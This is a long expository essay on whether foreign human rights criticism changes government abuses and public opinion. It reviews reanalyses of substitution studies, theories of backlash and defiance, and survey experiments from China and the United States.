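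The inference can fail in two ways. Criticism may lead one country to hold fairer elections while another, already fighting rebels, tortures more people. The averages will then show better elections and more torture, although neither government has replaced one abuse with the other. Criticism may also increase torture directly, for instance by angering the ruler, even when he has made no improvement that he wants to offset.

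Their method treats the criticism or treaty as an instrumental variable. Dividing its effect on the second abuse by its effect on the targeted right gives an estimate of how much the second abuse changes when the targeted right improves by one point. This estimate is valid only if the criticism or treaty affects the second abuse in no other way, which is seldom believable. So they assume a direct effect of some size, subtract it, and estimate again. Repeating this for a range of sizes shows which assumptions about the direct effect support the claim that governments replace one abuse with another.

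They applied the method to Yonatan Lupu's 2013 study of the treaty that Payne and Abouharb examined. Lupu had found better civil rights but more disappearances in countries that joined, and cautiously suggested that governments were turning to methods whose evidence is easier to hide. In the new analysis, members scored 0.06 better on freedom of association and 0.05 worse on disappearances, on scales of 0 to 2, and both results were statistically significant. On these rounded figures, a full-point gain in freedom of association would come with a worsening of about 0.8 points on disappearances.

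That estimate, however, was too imprecise to distinguish from zero (p = 0.177). It also shrinks quickly if joining the treaty worsened disappearances for reasons other than substitution. If those reasons accounted for 0.03 of the worsening, substitution would account for only 0.02, and the ratio would be only about −0.3.

A statistically significant result requires assuming that the treaty by itself would have reduced disappearances by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and that substitution more than cancelled this reduction. Such a reduction would be larger, in standardised terms, than the treaty's effect on freedom of association. That is hard to believe, especially since Lupu's theory was that the treaty would do little about disappearances, because courts struggle to get evidence of them.

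Hafner-Burton's results did not hold up well enough to be tested this way. Strezhnev and colleagues re-ran her analysis of Amnesty's criticism on years for which both outcomes were available and repaired missing population data, which gave them 2,173 country-years instead of 1,828. They found no significant gain in political rights after criticism for governments to offset. The rise in terror was also no longer significant when they controlled, as she had, for three years of earlier terror. It reappeared only when they controlled for a single year, and they suspect that this result reflects Amnesty's reaction to trends lasting several years. The re-analysis weakens her main finding about terror as well as the claim about substitution.

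Their test could miss some of the governments she has in mind, though. Freedom House may give no credit for an election in which soldiers frighten voters away, so a leader who offers critics a sham concession would show no improvement in political rights. The method also has less statistical power, as they acknowledge, so it could miss a modest amount of real substitution. They conclude that selection, in which critics target governments that are already deteriorating, is a far more likely explanation than deliberate offsetting. That seems right for the cross-national statistics, but it doesn't settle whether Abacha or Mugabe was deliberately replacing one abuse with another.

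### Telling a switch from two separate trends

Abuses tend to rise and fall together, because governments that torture usually commit other serious abuses too. Strezhnev and colleagues rightly treat this as a reason to doubt substitution, but substitution can happen even while every abuse is rising. In the invented example, suppose that unrest grows and the government now needs to silence 150 people. Without criticism, it would jail 120 and make 30 disappear. With criticism of jailing, it jails 110 and makes 40 disappear. Both numbers are higher than the original 80 and 20, so an observer would see a general crackdown, even though the criticism caused ten of the disappearances.

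Good evidence that a government is replacing one abuse with another would show the mix of abuses changing with the content of the criticism. If critics switch from torture to disappearances, for example, torture should become relatively more common again. Both changes should also occur in the same country, preferably within the same security force and among the same sort of victims. If police in the capital stop beating detained students while militias in a border province start killing villagers, the two changes are probably unrelated. Finally, the criticized abuse should fall before the other one rises, or at about the same time. A rise that began a year before the criticism needs another explanation.

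*Patterns of Civilian Victimization in Response to International Human Rights Condemnation*, a conference paper from April 2026, uses detailed local data on Myanmar to track how condemnation and attacks on civilians vary by region and over time. It also measures how intensely campaign groups monitor each area, which helps to distinguish a real increase in violence from better reporting.

Disappearances are especially hard to count because concealment is part of the definition. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (Baranowska and Kolaković-Bojović, 2025) defines an enforced disappearance as a deprivation of liberty by the state, or with its consent, followed by a refusal to admit it or by concealment of what happened to the person. Counts therefore depend on people reporting cases without detention records to confirm them, and a government that gets better at frightening relatives into silence will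 appear to have improved. Criticism can also raise the count, if relatives learn from a foreign campaign that there is someone they can report to.

Killings and disappearances also overlap. If soldiers start burying the people they shoot instead of leaving them in the street, recorded killings fall and recorded disappearances rise, even though just as many people are being killed. Scrutiny may have caused that change, and hiding the bodies is cruel to the families, but violence hasn't increased.

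The totals also don't show when a government changed its methods. The Conversation reports that the UN counted 45,120 active cases in 91 states in September 2017. That figure includes unsolved cases collected since 1980, so a man abducted decades ago still counts if nobody has found out what happened to him.

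## Why leaders and citizens resist criticism from outside

Whether a leader refuses a foreign demand, or does more of what the critics object to, depends on what the leader stands to gain and lose, which counts of abuses cannot show. Much of that depends on how citizens react when foreigners criticise their country.

### The leader's choice

A leader who weighs only political costs will comply when

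outside cost of refusing + domestic pressure to reform > cost of the reform + penalty for seeming to give in to foreigners

The outside cost covers lost aid, trade and reputation. Domestic pressure is the support a leader loses by refusing a reform that citizens want. The reform has its own cost, such as the loyalty of police officers who no longer get away with beating prisoners. The penalty is the support a leader loses for appearing to take orders from abroad, even among people who don't much care about the reform. This inequality is an illustration, not a published model, and the numbers below are invented.

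Suppose domestic pressure starts at 3 and the reform cost is 5. Without foreign criticism, the leader does not reform. Each unit of criticism adds 2 to the outside cost, 1 to domestic pressure, and either 2 or 4 to the penalty.

| Strength of criticism | Reasons to comply | Reasons to refuse, if the penalty grows by 2 | Reasons to refuse, if the penalty grows by 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
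| 1 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 | 12 | 11 | 17 |

With the smaller penalty, persistent critics succeed at strength 3, but with the larger one, each extra unit of criticism moves the leader further from complying. Criticism can also block a reform that would have happened anyway. If domestic pressure had started at 6, the leader would have reformed without foreign involvement, but with the larger penalty, criticism at strength 2 makes the same leader refuse, by 13 to 12. Abuses stay level in that case, so comparing them before and after the criticism would not reveal the harm.

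So far the leader has only refused to improve. Conduct gets worse when a second condition also holds:

domestic reward for violating more openly > extra outside cost + other costs of the violation

Suppose jailing a dozen more activists would do a leader 2 units of harm by provoking protests and 1 unit of good by pleasing hardliners. He leaves them alone. Then a foreign government demands their protection. Jailing them would now also show his independence, which raises the benefit to 5, while the foreign government can add only 1 to the harm. He jails them because the benefit of 5 exceeds the harm of 3. If the critics could have added 4, he would have left the activists alone. This is one reason loud criticism from a country with little leverage is risky.

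*Backlash*, Terman's 2016 doctoral dissertation, describes how foreign criticism helps politicians who already oppose what the critics want and makes compliance harder for those who might have agreed to it. It also exposes local activists to accusations that they work for foreigners. Pakistan's president, for example, barred Mukhtar Mai, a rape survivor and human rights campaigner, from travelling abroad because he wanted to protect the country's image.

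She also distinguishes defiance from resistance. A government that resists opposes the demand whoever makes it, and sustained pressure wears it down. A defiant government rejects the critic, so more pressure strengthens its refusal. The best-known account of human rights campaigning, the "spiral model" of Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink, originally predicted resistance. In that version, the government denies the charges, accuses its critics of imperialism, and gives way if they keep going. Snyder notes that a later version allows for resistance that lasts, for instance in wartime or in autocracies. An angry first response fits either pattern, so critics can't tell from it whether to persist or stop.

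Some leaders may even welcome the criticism. At the end of 2015, Israel's ambassador to the United States, Ron Dermer, announced that all his embassy's holiday gifts would come from the occupied West Bank and Golan Heights. He presented this as an answer to the European Union's decision to label goods from the occupied territories. The gesture required almost nothing of him and would have made no sense without that decision.

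### How large is the penalty for giving in?

The political scientist James Fearon described a similar penalty, "audience costs", which leaders suffer at home when they back down in an international dispute, because opponents can accuse them of losing the country's honour. In *State shaming often ineffective*, an interview from Stanford's research centre CISAC, Terman suggests that democracies may therefore be more prone to defiance, since elected leaders depend more on their voters. That would help to explain why Hendrix and Wong found that criticism worked better in autocracies, although they attributed this to what citizens already knew.

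But the penalty may be smaller than this suggests. According to Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), which describes research with Nicholas Sambanis, citizens care more about whether a leader seems competent than about reputation. If that is right, a leader who makes a modest reform in exchange for restored aid could present the deal as a good bargain. Researchers have also mostly applied the idea of audience costs to leaders who fail to carry out their own threats, and voters may judge a leader who accepts a foreigner's complaint differently.

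In the formal model in *Shaming Paris* (Melnick and Smith 2024), the threat of shaming makes governments try harder, the opposite of a backlash. Governments promise to cut emissions and then choose how much effort to make. If an imperfect signal of that effort falls short of the promise, the party in power risks being shamed. The compliance inequality gives the same result when the penalty for giving in is small. That penalty may well be small here, because it is hard to accuse a government of obeying foreigners when it is keeping its own promise.

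### Shame, anger and contempt

Snyder's theory explains why citizens might impose the penalty. He relies on psychologists' distinction between guilt, which concerns something a person did, and shame, which concerns a flaw in the person. Someone who feels guilty can apologise and repair the damage, but someone who feels ashamed may believe that no repair is possible and may turn on whoever caused the feeling. In 1971 the psychologist Helen Lewis, who had studied transcripts of therapy sessions, described how unacknowledged shame can become "humiliated fury".

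Snyder extends this to nations through the psychologist Henri Tajfel's social identity theory, which holds that people take part of their self-esteem from the standing of their groups. Tajfel put people into meaningless groups at random and found that they favoured their own group's members, even when this left the group with less overall. Snyder concedes that the participants had learned group loyalty all their lives, so the experiments can't show that self-esteem was the reason. But loyalty learned from childhood would obstruct a foreign critic just as much.

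Contempt strengthens resistance to criticism, because people who think that outsiders despise them may also fear for their group's independence and safety. Religious leaders and politicians can then use existing networks and familiar traditions to recruit people who feel offended. Snyder worries most that the resistance will build lasting movements and institutions, which can outlive the criticism that provoked them.

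Snyder's most concrete example is the campaign of British churches against female genital cutting in Kenya in the 1920s and 1930s, which the independence leader Jomo Kenyatta used as an example of cultural imperialism. Snyder cites Elizabeth Boyle's comparison of two areas. In Kabare, where the clergy discussed the practice with local people, the rate of cutting had fallen to 35 percent by the end of the century. In Kigare, where the clergy shamed and excommunicated people, it was still around 60 percent. A comparison of two areas over some seventy years can't prove much, especially as Boyle found that mothers' income outside the home and access to world media were the strongest predictors of an intention not to cut.

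Snyder is less sure that politicians feel shame themselves, because criticism is routine for them. China's replies to its critics around 2001 included indignant official papers, appeals to cultural difference and vague promises. He thinks these could equally be signs of shame or a public relations strategy. The inequality applies either way, since a calm leader can still respond to angry citizens. This also partly answers the objection that states have no feelings. Terman, too, thinks defiance usually begins with the public, though she allows that leaders "have psyches like everyone else".

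### Insiders and outsiders

People resent criticism of their group more when it comes from an outsider, even if the words are identical. Psychologists call this the intergroup sensitivity effect. In the original experiments, reported in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't* (Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson, 2002), people were more defensive about criticism from outsiders than from insiders, but welcomed praise equally from both.

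Matthew Hornsey attributes resistance to outside criticism to suspicion about the critic's motives. *It's ok if we say it* (University of Queensland, 2004) explains that listeners assume an insider has the group's interests at heart, and that defensiveness towards outsiders does not seem to depend on their qualifications or experience. If so, a foreign critic gains little by being better informed. Terman describes a similar reaction in Nigeria, where activists said that some officials became more committed to carrying out Amina Lawal's sentence of stoning after receiving protest letters with Western postage.

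Insiders lose their advantage if they seem disloyal. Drawing on Hornsey's later work, Terman describes unwritten rules that critics should not complain in front of outsiders and should keep quiet while their group is in conflict with another. A local activist who gives evidence to a foreign parliament breaks the first rule and quite possibly the second.

The effect may not come from defending one's own group at all. Adelman and Verkuyten (2019), in *Rules of engagement*, gave 808 ethnic Dutch people a story about a man in Gouda who had put up a poster. He was called either Johan Kok or Yusuf Hamdi, and the poster blamed either the Dutch or refugees for the problems surrounding the reception of refugees. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7:

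- Johan blaming the Dutch scored 3.75, but only 2.96 when he blamed refugees.
- Yusuf blaming refugees scored 3.21, and 2.92 when he blamed the Dutch.

Johan lost support by blaming refugees, which suggests that people were not simply protecting their own side. They seem to follow a general rule that criticism of a group should come from inside it. A government that denounces a foreign country may therefore also irritate bystanders, and perhaps some of its own citizens. However, the story described Yusuf as born and raised in the Netherlands, so it is unclear who counted as an outsider.

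Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, warn that most of the classic studies had too few participants to be reliable. *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (2023) does report the effect in a new setting, among African American, European American and Latino students. But participants in these experiments mostly rated a critic or a message. Citizens' dislike of a foreign critic would raise the penalty leaders face for giving in, or weaken domestic pressure on them, but it would not reward them for worse conduct. To explain that reward, Terman draws on research on polarisation, which finds that people who see a rival group on one side of an issue tend to move towards the other side to emphasise the difference. Experiments that show citizens foreign criticism of their own government test this reaction more directly.

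### Punishment that produces defiance

Criminologists face a similar problem, because punishment sometimes makes offenders worse. John Braithwaite distinguishes two kinds of shaming. Reintegrative shaming is respectful, condemns the act but not the person, and ends with a ceremony that brings the offender back into the community. Stigmatisation casts him out and makes "offender" the main thing people know about him. He loses respectable opportunities and finds company among people who admire what he did. Braithwaite (2018) also argues that under most conditions punishment provokes defiance that outweighs its deterrent effect.

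States sometimes follow the second path. Snyder thinks "pariah" states, shunned by other governments, look for allies among fellow outcasts. The first path is harder to reproduce internationally, because Braithwaite expects it to work best where people depend on one another and share a culture. Governments can also manipulate it. One scholar recommended Rwanda's community courts, the *gacaca*, as reintegrative shaming after the 1994 genocide, but Snyder points to considerable evidence that Paul Kagame's government used them to control potential opponents.

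Lawrence Sherman puts more weight on whether the punishment is fair. *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance* (Sherman, 1993) argues that punishment can reduce later crime, increase it or make no difference. Offenders who think their punishment is fair can acknowledge their shame, and are then more likely to be deterred. Those who think it unfair may deny the shame and take pride in offending again. *Defiance Theory & Life Course Explanations of Persistent Offending* explains that unfair punishment does not always have this effect, because the response also depends on how strongly the offender is tied to society. Terman adapted Sherman's definition of defiance to governments and made the relationship between critic and target central to her own theory.

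These theories overlap, but they imply different advice. A foreign government might publish an accurate, courteous report on beatings in another country's prisons when its own prisons are no better. Hornsey would expect people to distrust the report just because foreigners wrote it, and his findings suggest having a local critic make the case. Snyder would be less worried than usual, because the report condemns conduct and not the nation's character. On Sherman's theory, the hypocrisy could provoke defiance even if the wording is polite, so the critic should start with its own prisons. Braithwaite would ask whether the accused government could clear its name by stopping the beatings.

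### Does Snyder underrate shaming?

Snyder's opponents can point to statistical studies that found improvement after criticism, such as Gruffydd-Jones's work on Chinese prisoners, and to the many case studies that Terman lists. Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons find strong evidence that officials care about international ratings and rankings. Snyder accepts that rankings shame or at least annoy officials, but he sees less evidence that they create strong social pressure to comply. He notes that where compliance improved, other conditions helped, such as democracy or a message that matched citizens' values.

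Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Snyder's narrow use of "shaming" excludes most factual reports and many rankings, so their successes aren't evidence against his theory. The theory also fits some abuses better than others. He cites Amanda Murdie's finding that criticism of torture and similar abuses did more good than criticism over women's rights, where critics and targets disagree more about what is right. Most people don't regard police torture as part of their national identity, and a government that stops it has less to fear from offended citizens. Attacking a marriage custom or a religious law is much more likely to produce the reaction he describes.

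He allows for exceptions even there. Chinese nationalists campaigned successfully against foot-binding by arguing that it made China look backward to the rest of the world. Their argument depended on foreign disapproval, so outside opinion helped once insiders took it up.

Snyder's argument also leaves out the effect of shaming on other governments. Terman notes that shaming may deter others even when it fails to make the offender feel ashamed. A critic might accept defiance from one government to warn others, and researchers who studied only the target would see only the failure. Braithwaite thinks punishment can also deter others, but expects the effect to be slight.

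## Public reactions to foreign criticism in surveys and experiments

Snyder and Terman expect citizens to take offence when foreigners criticise their country, and to turn on leaders who seem to give in. Researchers have tested the first idea by showing people foreign criticism and asking their opinions. In some experiments people became more satisfied with the criticised conduct, and in others they turned against it. Much of the backlash in these experiments may not happen outside them, because the people who react badly would often not have read the criticism otherwise.

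### How an experiment isolates the effect of criticism

Suppose 60 percent of people who have heard about foreign criticism approve of their government, compared with 50 percent of people who haven't. The criticism may have raised approval, or government supporters may just follow the news more closely. In a survey experiment, the researcher randomly chooses who reads the criticism, then asks everyone the same questions. If each group has several hundred people, the groups should be similar on average, even in ways nobody measured. A ten-point gap in approval would then probably be an effect of the criticism.

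Experiments also avoid the main problem with the studies of repression, which is that critics choose their targets. *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (Tingley and Tomz 2022) gives this as a reason for running experiments.

Results also depend on which opinion the researcher measures. In *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) distinguishes between people's views of the criticised conduct, their views of the government and country in general, and their support for activists who want the conduct to change. A single experiment can find a backlash on one and compliance on another.

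### Chinese citizens and women's rights

The clearest backlash comes from China. Gruffydd-Jones (2018), in *Citizens and Condemnation*, surveyed 1,200 Chinese internet users in February 2016. He asked about women's rights because researchers in China can't safely question people about more sensitive abuses. One group read nothing beforehand. Another read that a United States spokeswoman had criticised the state of women's rights in China the day before and said the government must improve it. A third read the same criticism from an African Union spokeswoman.

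People who read the American criticism were 6.6 percentage points less likely than the first group to say that women's rights in China were not good enough, and 7.7 points less willing to sign a petition for improvements. The criticism from the African Union had no effect. *Hostile Forces* (Gruffydd-Jones 2022), a book on how the Chinese Communist Party resists human rights pressure, notes for comparison that women were about 12 points more likely than men to say that women's rights fell short. Reading two sentences from an American official therefore shifted opinion by more than half the difference between the sexes.

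The reaction was stronger among people with more national pride and among those who distrusted Washington's policy towards China. It was also stronger among people who liked the United States as a country, so simple anti-Americanism doesn't explain it. Among respondents who had read no criticism, young women believed most strongly in equal rights, and a women's rights campaign would hope to recruit them. The effect was at least as large among young women, so it didn't come only from conservatives.

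Respondents may have been only briefly annoyed and answered to annoy the Americans in return. Gruffydd-Jones also interviewed 100 people in public places, and many thought the United States made such comments only to attack China. But many also defended the state of women's rights in China by pointing to progress over time, which suggests that they were working out counterarguments and not just reacting out of annoyance. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that the change of opinion lasted beyond the interview.

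### What people did after reading the news

A second experiment, in early 2018, came closer to measuring behaviour. Gruffydd-Jones gave 1,211 Chinese internet users a story about an invented women's foundation, written in the style of the state news agency Xinhua. Some read only that the foundation existed. Others read that the authorities had closed it and that foreign media had covered the closure. Another group read that American officials had criticised China over the closure and called for the foundation to reopen.

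Reading about the closure without American criticism seems to have made people slightly more concerned. Of this group, 47.7 percent said that women's rights were not good enough, compared with 40.4 percent of those who read only about the foundation. Respondents then saw a social media post from activists who wanted the centre reopened, and 67.5 percent of those who had read about the closure without the criticism "liked" it. People whose story included American criticism were 9.5 percentage points less likely to like the post, and 12.4 points less likely to pick a women's rights group when asked to vote on which organisation should receive a $150 donation.

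Both groups learned about the closure, so the fall in support must have come from the American criticism. Some of the lost donations apparently went to a group defending China's claims in the South China Sea, because American criticism increased its share but not those of animal rights and police groups. The criticism led readers to think about rivalry with the United States rather than the foundation's lawyers. In versions where the foundation was Tibetan, American criticism cut support for the activists still further, by 6.3 points for likes and 10.5 for donations.

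In both experiments the backlash disappeared when the American spokesperson blamed China's leaders and not its people. The 2016 result is weak evidence because everyone who had read the first criticism later saw the extra sentence and answered the question again, and people may change their answers the second time for other reasons. In 2018, however, that version of the story was assigned at random and the backlash disappeared again, so the finding probably holds. It also fits Snyder's view that attacks on who people are do more damage than complaints about what a government has done.

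### Obama's meeting with the Dalai Lama

Experiments like these use a few sentences on a screen, while a natural experiment uses a real event that happens to divide people into comparable groups. In *Meeting the Dalai Lama and Perceptions of Democracy in China*, Gruffydd-Jones studied one such event from July 2011. Interviewers were halfway through a national survey, the Asian Barometer, when the White House announced that President Obama would meet the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader, the next day. Chinese state media covered it heavily on 17 July and presented it as American criticism of human rights in Tibet.

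He compared people interviewed in the five days before the news with those interviewed in the five days from 17 July, 1,525 people in all. Respondents rated how democratic China was on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Average rating of democracy in China | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 6.63 | 7.20 |
| Above-average national pride | 6.77 | 7.66 |
| Below-average national pride | 6.37 | 6.49 |

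Almost all of the increase came from the more patriotic respondents. Among people who said they preferred democracy, the share who thought China undemocratic fell from 9.83 percent before the meeting to 4.95 percent after it. People who hold both views would be the natural supporters of political reform.

The groups differed in age and in interest in politics, and interviewers worked in different places on different days. To account for this, *Meeting the Dalai Lama and Perceptions of Democracy in China* compares people within the same province and reweights the groups until they match. It also checks ratings of democracy in Japan and India, which didn't change. They probably would have changed too if the kind of people answering had changed.

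Other news is harder to rule out as a cause. Attackers used bombs and knives in Hotan, western China, on 18 July, and newspapers began covering the attack on the 19th, within the five days. But when Gruffydd-Jones tried every date in July as the dividing line, only 17 July produced a highly significant rise among patriotic respondents. State newspapers also published glowing stories about Tibet alongside their reports of the meeting. Gruffydd-Jones points out that equally glowing stories earlier in the month had no such effect, but acknowledges that people may have been giving interviewers the answers they thought the coverage called for.

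### Is this a rally effect?

The 2011 Chinese results seem to show a rally effect, which is a rise in support for a government when outsiders attack it. After the meeting, people were more likely to say that their political system deserved their support and could solve the country's problems. They also judged the economy and the level of corruption somewhat more favourably, although neither has anything to do with Tibet.

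Gruffydd-Jones nevertheless doubts that people were reacting as they do to threats such as terrorist attacks, which tend to make them more patriotic and more authoritarian. National pride did not rise, and the share of people who thought democracy always preferable to other systems went up from 81.3 to 88.7 percent. In the 2018 experiment, too, American criticism didn't make people more likely to identify as Chinese. He thinks that people who already cared about China's standing were protecting it by speaking well of the country. Calling China democratic is praise only if democracy is a good thing, which might explain why approval of democracy also increased, but this is a guess, since he had predicted little change.

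Whether fear or pride explains the extra support is disputed, but the government gains from it either way. The explanation does affect who is likely to react. Fear might rally the whole public, but a defensive reaction comes mostly from people who were already patriotic, so a country with few of them should see less of it.

### Americans and the Paris Agreement

Tingley and Tomz found the opposite of a backlash in the United States. Their main experiment, in autumn 2018, had 2,884 participants. Because President Trump had announced that the country would leave the Paris Agreement, they could ask Americans to imagine a future government that rejoined and pledged to cut carbon emissions by 25 percent within ten years (the deadline is in the article's appendix).

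Participants then read, at random, that the government had passed no new laws, laws that would cut emissions by 5 percent, or laws that would cut them by the full 25 percent. Half also read that "many countries said the US should be ashamed of itself", and why. Finally, participants were asked whether they approved of what the government had done.

| What the government did | Approval without criticism | Approval with criticism |
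| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5 percent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25 percent | 73% | 70% |

Foreign criticism lowered approval of the government by 22 points when the government had kept only part of its promise, and by almost nothing otherwise. Tingley and Tomz explain this through ambivalence. Most Americans already disapproved of doing nothing, so foreign critics told them nothing new. When the government had kept its promise, people could see that the criticism was unfair. The partial cut of 5 percent gave people reasons both to approve and to disapprove, and critics drew attention to the reasons to disapprove. Some of the pattern must also be arithmetic, because approval that starts at 17 percent cannot fall by 22 points.

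Foreign criticism gives a government that wants to be popular more reason to make a larger cut. Without criticism, moving from a 5 percent cut to a 25 percent cut raises approval by 9 points. If foreigners criticise the government only when it falls short, the same move raises approval by about 30 points, from 42 to 73 percent.

In the same figures, a modest cut earns a government 47 points more approval than doing nothing when there is no criticism, but only 26 points more when there is. A government that can't get a 25 percent cut through its legislature therefore has less reason to try for 5 percent if critics will denounce it anyway. Critics who treat every shortfall as shameful could end up with smaller cuts, even though this effect is not a backlash.

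Criticism of the 5 percent cut lowered approval in both parties, by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. When the government had kept its promise and foreigners criticised it anyway, approval among Republicans rose by 5 points. This small rise may be due to chance, but it is consistent with the idea that unfair criticism annoys people who were already sceptical of the critics.

The fourth experiment, with 2,878 people in January 2021, varied who criticised the policy. Criticism of the 5 percent cut by "many countries" lowered approval by 19 points. Criticism by American allies alone, or by countries that were not allies, had similar effects, and the differences followed no clear pattern. But "countries that were not US allies" could mean India or Switzerland as well as China, so the result doesn't show how Americans would react to criticism from a named rival.

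### Why the results differ

Other experiments are similarly divided. Gruffydd-Jones lists Tingley and Tomz's work and Koliev, Page and Tallberg (2022) among the studies in which foreign criticism made people more disapproving and more supportive of reform. He lists a larger number in which it made people more supportive of their government. In one of these, Abramson, Menon and Gitlin (2025), criticism by non-Israelis made Israelis less supportive of efforts to improve Palestinians' human rights.

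Cross-country studies by Davis and colleagues and by Ausderan, however, found that people in publicly criticised countries became less likely to believe that their government respected human rights. According to *Meeting the Dalai Lama and Perceptions of Democracy in China*, these studies rest on few observations, and the effect may be limited to liberal democracies.

Several differences between the Chinese and American experiments could account for their opposite results. The critic was a named rival in the Chinese experiment and "many countries" in the American one. The Americans read that their own government had broken a promise, while the Chinese read a demand from outside. Americans have also long disagreed among themselves about climate policy, so those who sided with the foreign critics already had many fellow citizens who agreed with them. Finally, the Americans were reading about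 an imaginary future, which may be easier to stay calm about.

No experiment described here varied all of these factors at once, so we can't tell how much each one matters. The broken promise probably matters a good deal, because critics who accuse a government of bad faith are judging it by its own words, which is much harder to call foreign interference.

Rankings are a middle case, since they criticise a country through dry comparison. In Efrat and Yair's Israeli experiment, only the false report of a bottom ranking clearly reduced support for action. In 2018, Gruffydd-Jones told some of his Chinese respondents that China ranked below the United States, Russia and Vietnam on gender equality, which had no effect on their support for activists. A middling or poor ranking probably doesn't provoke most people.

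### Who would have read the criticism anyway?

All of these experiments share a weakness that researchers call forced exposure. The experimenter shows people the criticism whether or not they would otherwise have seen it. Outside the survey, many people skip such news, and a government may censor it.

This can reverse an effect as well as exaggerate it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fifth of a population seeks out foreign criticism and becomes 10 points more supportive of the government after reading it, while the other four-fifths would become 5 points less supportive if they read it. In an experiment that shows the criticism to everyone, support falls by 2 points on average, because 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2. But if only the people who seek it out read it, support in the country rises by 2 points.

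Gruffydd-Jones ran an experiment to test whether something like this happens. In June 2021 he recruited 1,163 Chinese internet users and asked which of three articles they would like to read. The choices were an article headlined "The U.S. condemns China's COVID-19 response", one about foreign students in Guangzhou getting vaccinated, and one about monster films losing their appeal. After they answered, he randomly assigned them to read either the American criticism or the film article, regardless of their choice. In the American criticism, the US Secretary of State accused China of concealing the epidemic and taking none of the necessary measures against it, and held China responsible for the global spread.

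Just over a third of the people, 397, chose to read the criticism. Nationalists were less likely to choose it: 61.5 percent of those who did had above-average nationalism, compared with 73.6 percent of everyone else. (One sentence in the article reverses this, but the table is clear.) He had predicted that nationalists would be keener to read it, perhaps because they enjoy getting angry at it. Interest in the news and knowledge of American politics made no difference to the choice.

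Reading the criticism had almost no effect on the people who had chosen it. Most of the estimates for them were below one point, and none was statistically significant. People who had preferred another article did react:

- Their satisfaction with the central government rose by 3 points and with local government by 4.8 points.
- They were 3.2 points more likely to call China the best country in the world, and 5.2 points more likely to call it democratic.
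- Their opinion of how the authorities had handled COVID-19 hardly changed.
- Their support for independent inquiries into the early handling of the outbreak rose by 5 to 6 points.

The criticism produced a rally effect but did not change people's views of the pandemic. Gruffydd-Jones suggests that people had already formed their views of COVID-19 policy from a year of living under it. Criticism might change more minds on a subject people know little about.

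The result on inquiries is odd, because supporting an investigation looks like compliance. The article may have made people worry about the virus, which would also explain why it increased their support for an inquiry into the American response. Or people who felt insulted may have wanted an inquiry that would clear their government's name. He leans towards the second explanation, because the effect was concentrated among nationalists and people who disliked the United States. If he is right, only an inquiry that found in China's favour would satisfy them. The difference between the two groups is also less certain for support for an inquiry (p = 0.092) than for support for the government (p = 0.031).

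### How much backlash that leaves

About 66 percent of the sample preferred not to read the criticism, and reading it raised their satisfaction with the central government by 3 points. If the effect on the remaining 34 percent was zero, the usual experimental result, an average across the whole sample, would be a rise of roughly 2 points.

| Who reads the criticism | Rise in satisfaction across the whole sample |
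| --- | --- |
| Only people who would choose it | 0 points |
| They and a quarter of the others | 0.5 points |
| They and half of the others | 1 point |
| Everyone, as in an ordinary experiment | 2 points |

Ordinary experiments measure the effect in the bottom row. Gruffydd-Jones argues that most foreign criticism reaches only people who look for it, so real life is usually closer to the top row, and many of the backlashes found in earlier experiments may not occur in practice. By the same reasoning, the 6.6-point effect in his own women's rights experiment is probably larger than the effect American statements normally have on Chinese opinion.

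All his participants saw the headline about American condemnation, including those who then read about monster films, so the experiment measures only what the full article adds to the headline. This probably understates the backlash, and it makes a finding of no effect among willing readers less reliable. There were also only about 200 willing readers in each half of the experiment, too few to detect a small change. The sample was younger, better educated and more urban than China as a whole.

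The experiment can address some alternative explanations, such as the possibility that people were irritated at not getting the article they wanted and took it out on the Americans. Everyone who asked for the vaccination story got a different article, but only those who got the criticism became more favourable to the government.

The bigger problem is that his conclusion depends on how many people hear the criticism, and COVID-19 is a poor example of criticism that few people hear. In a pilot survey two months earlier, 174 of 210 respondents said they had already heard foreign criticism of China's pandemic policies, and nationalists were as likely to have heard it as anyone else. A public quarrel between two great powers can reach nearly everyone. His argument applies better to less publicized criticism, such as a human rights group's report that gets two paragraphs in the foreign press.

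Governments can also decide which criticism people hear. Gruffydd-Jones collected 1,337 instances of foreign human rights pressure on China between 1979 and 2011 and found that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had reported 228 of them. It reported about five times as much American pressure in the four weeks after a geopolitical incident between China and the United States as it did at other times. It almost never reported criticism that revealed details of a particular abuse. So Chinese readers mostly heard general complaints from a rival, often at moments of tension, which is the kind of criticism most likely to put them on the defensive.

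Nationalist readers would rather avoid foreign criticism, so a government that wants a backlash has to put it in front of people who didn't ask for it. This may be why nationalist newspapers print so much of it. Gruffydd-Jones advises campaigners who fear a backlash to keep their criticism out of pro-government media in the target country, but they may not be able to, since editors there decide what to print. The readers in his study who were willing to read the criticism didn't turn against their government either. Criticism that reaches only such readers may be harmless, but on this evidence it doesn't build domestic pressure for reform.

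### From opinions to action

Public opinion matters here mainly if people act on it or governments respond to it. There are signs of both in China. According to Gruffydd-Jones, public anger about wrongful executions drove reforms, and death penalty convictions then fell by 75 percent between 2002 and 2013. Protests against lockdowns, the largest wave of protest in a decade, helped end the lockdowns. If foreign criticism makes people less willing to complain about their government, it may weaken this pressure.

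Foreign criticism has also led Chinese citizens to protest against the critics. In March 2008 security forces put down riots in Tibet, and Western leaders condemned the crackdown. President Nicolas Sarkozy of France suggested he might not attend the opening of the Beijing Olympics. Chinese citizens marched outside embassies, campaigned online against foreign media and boycotted French businesses, including the supermarket chain Carrefour.

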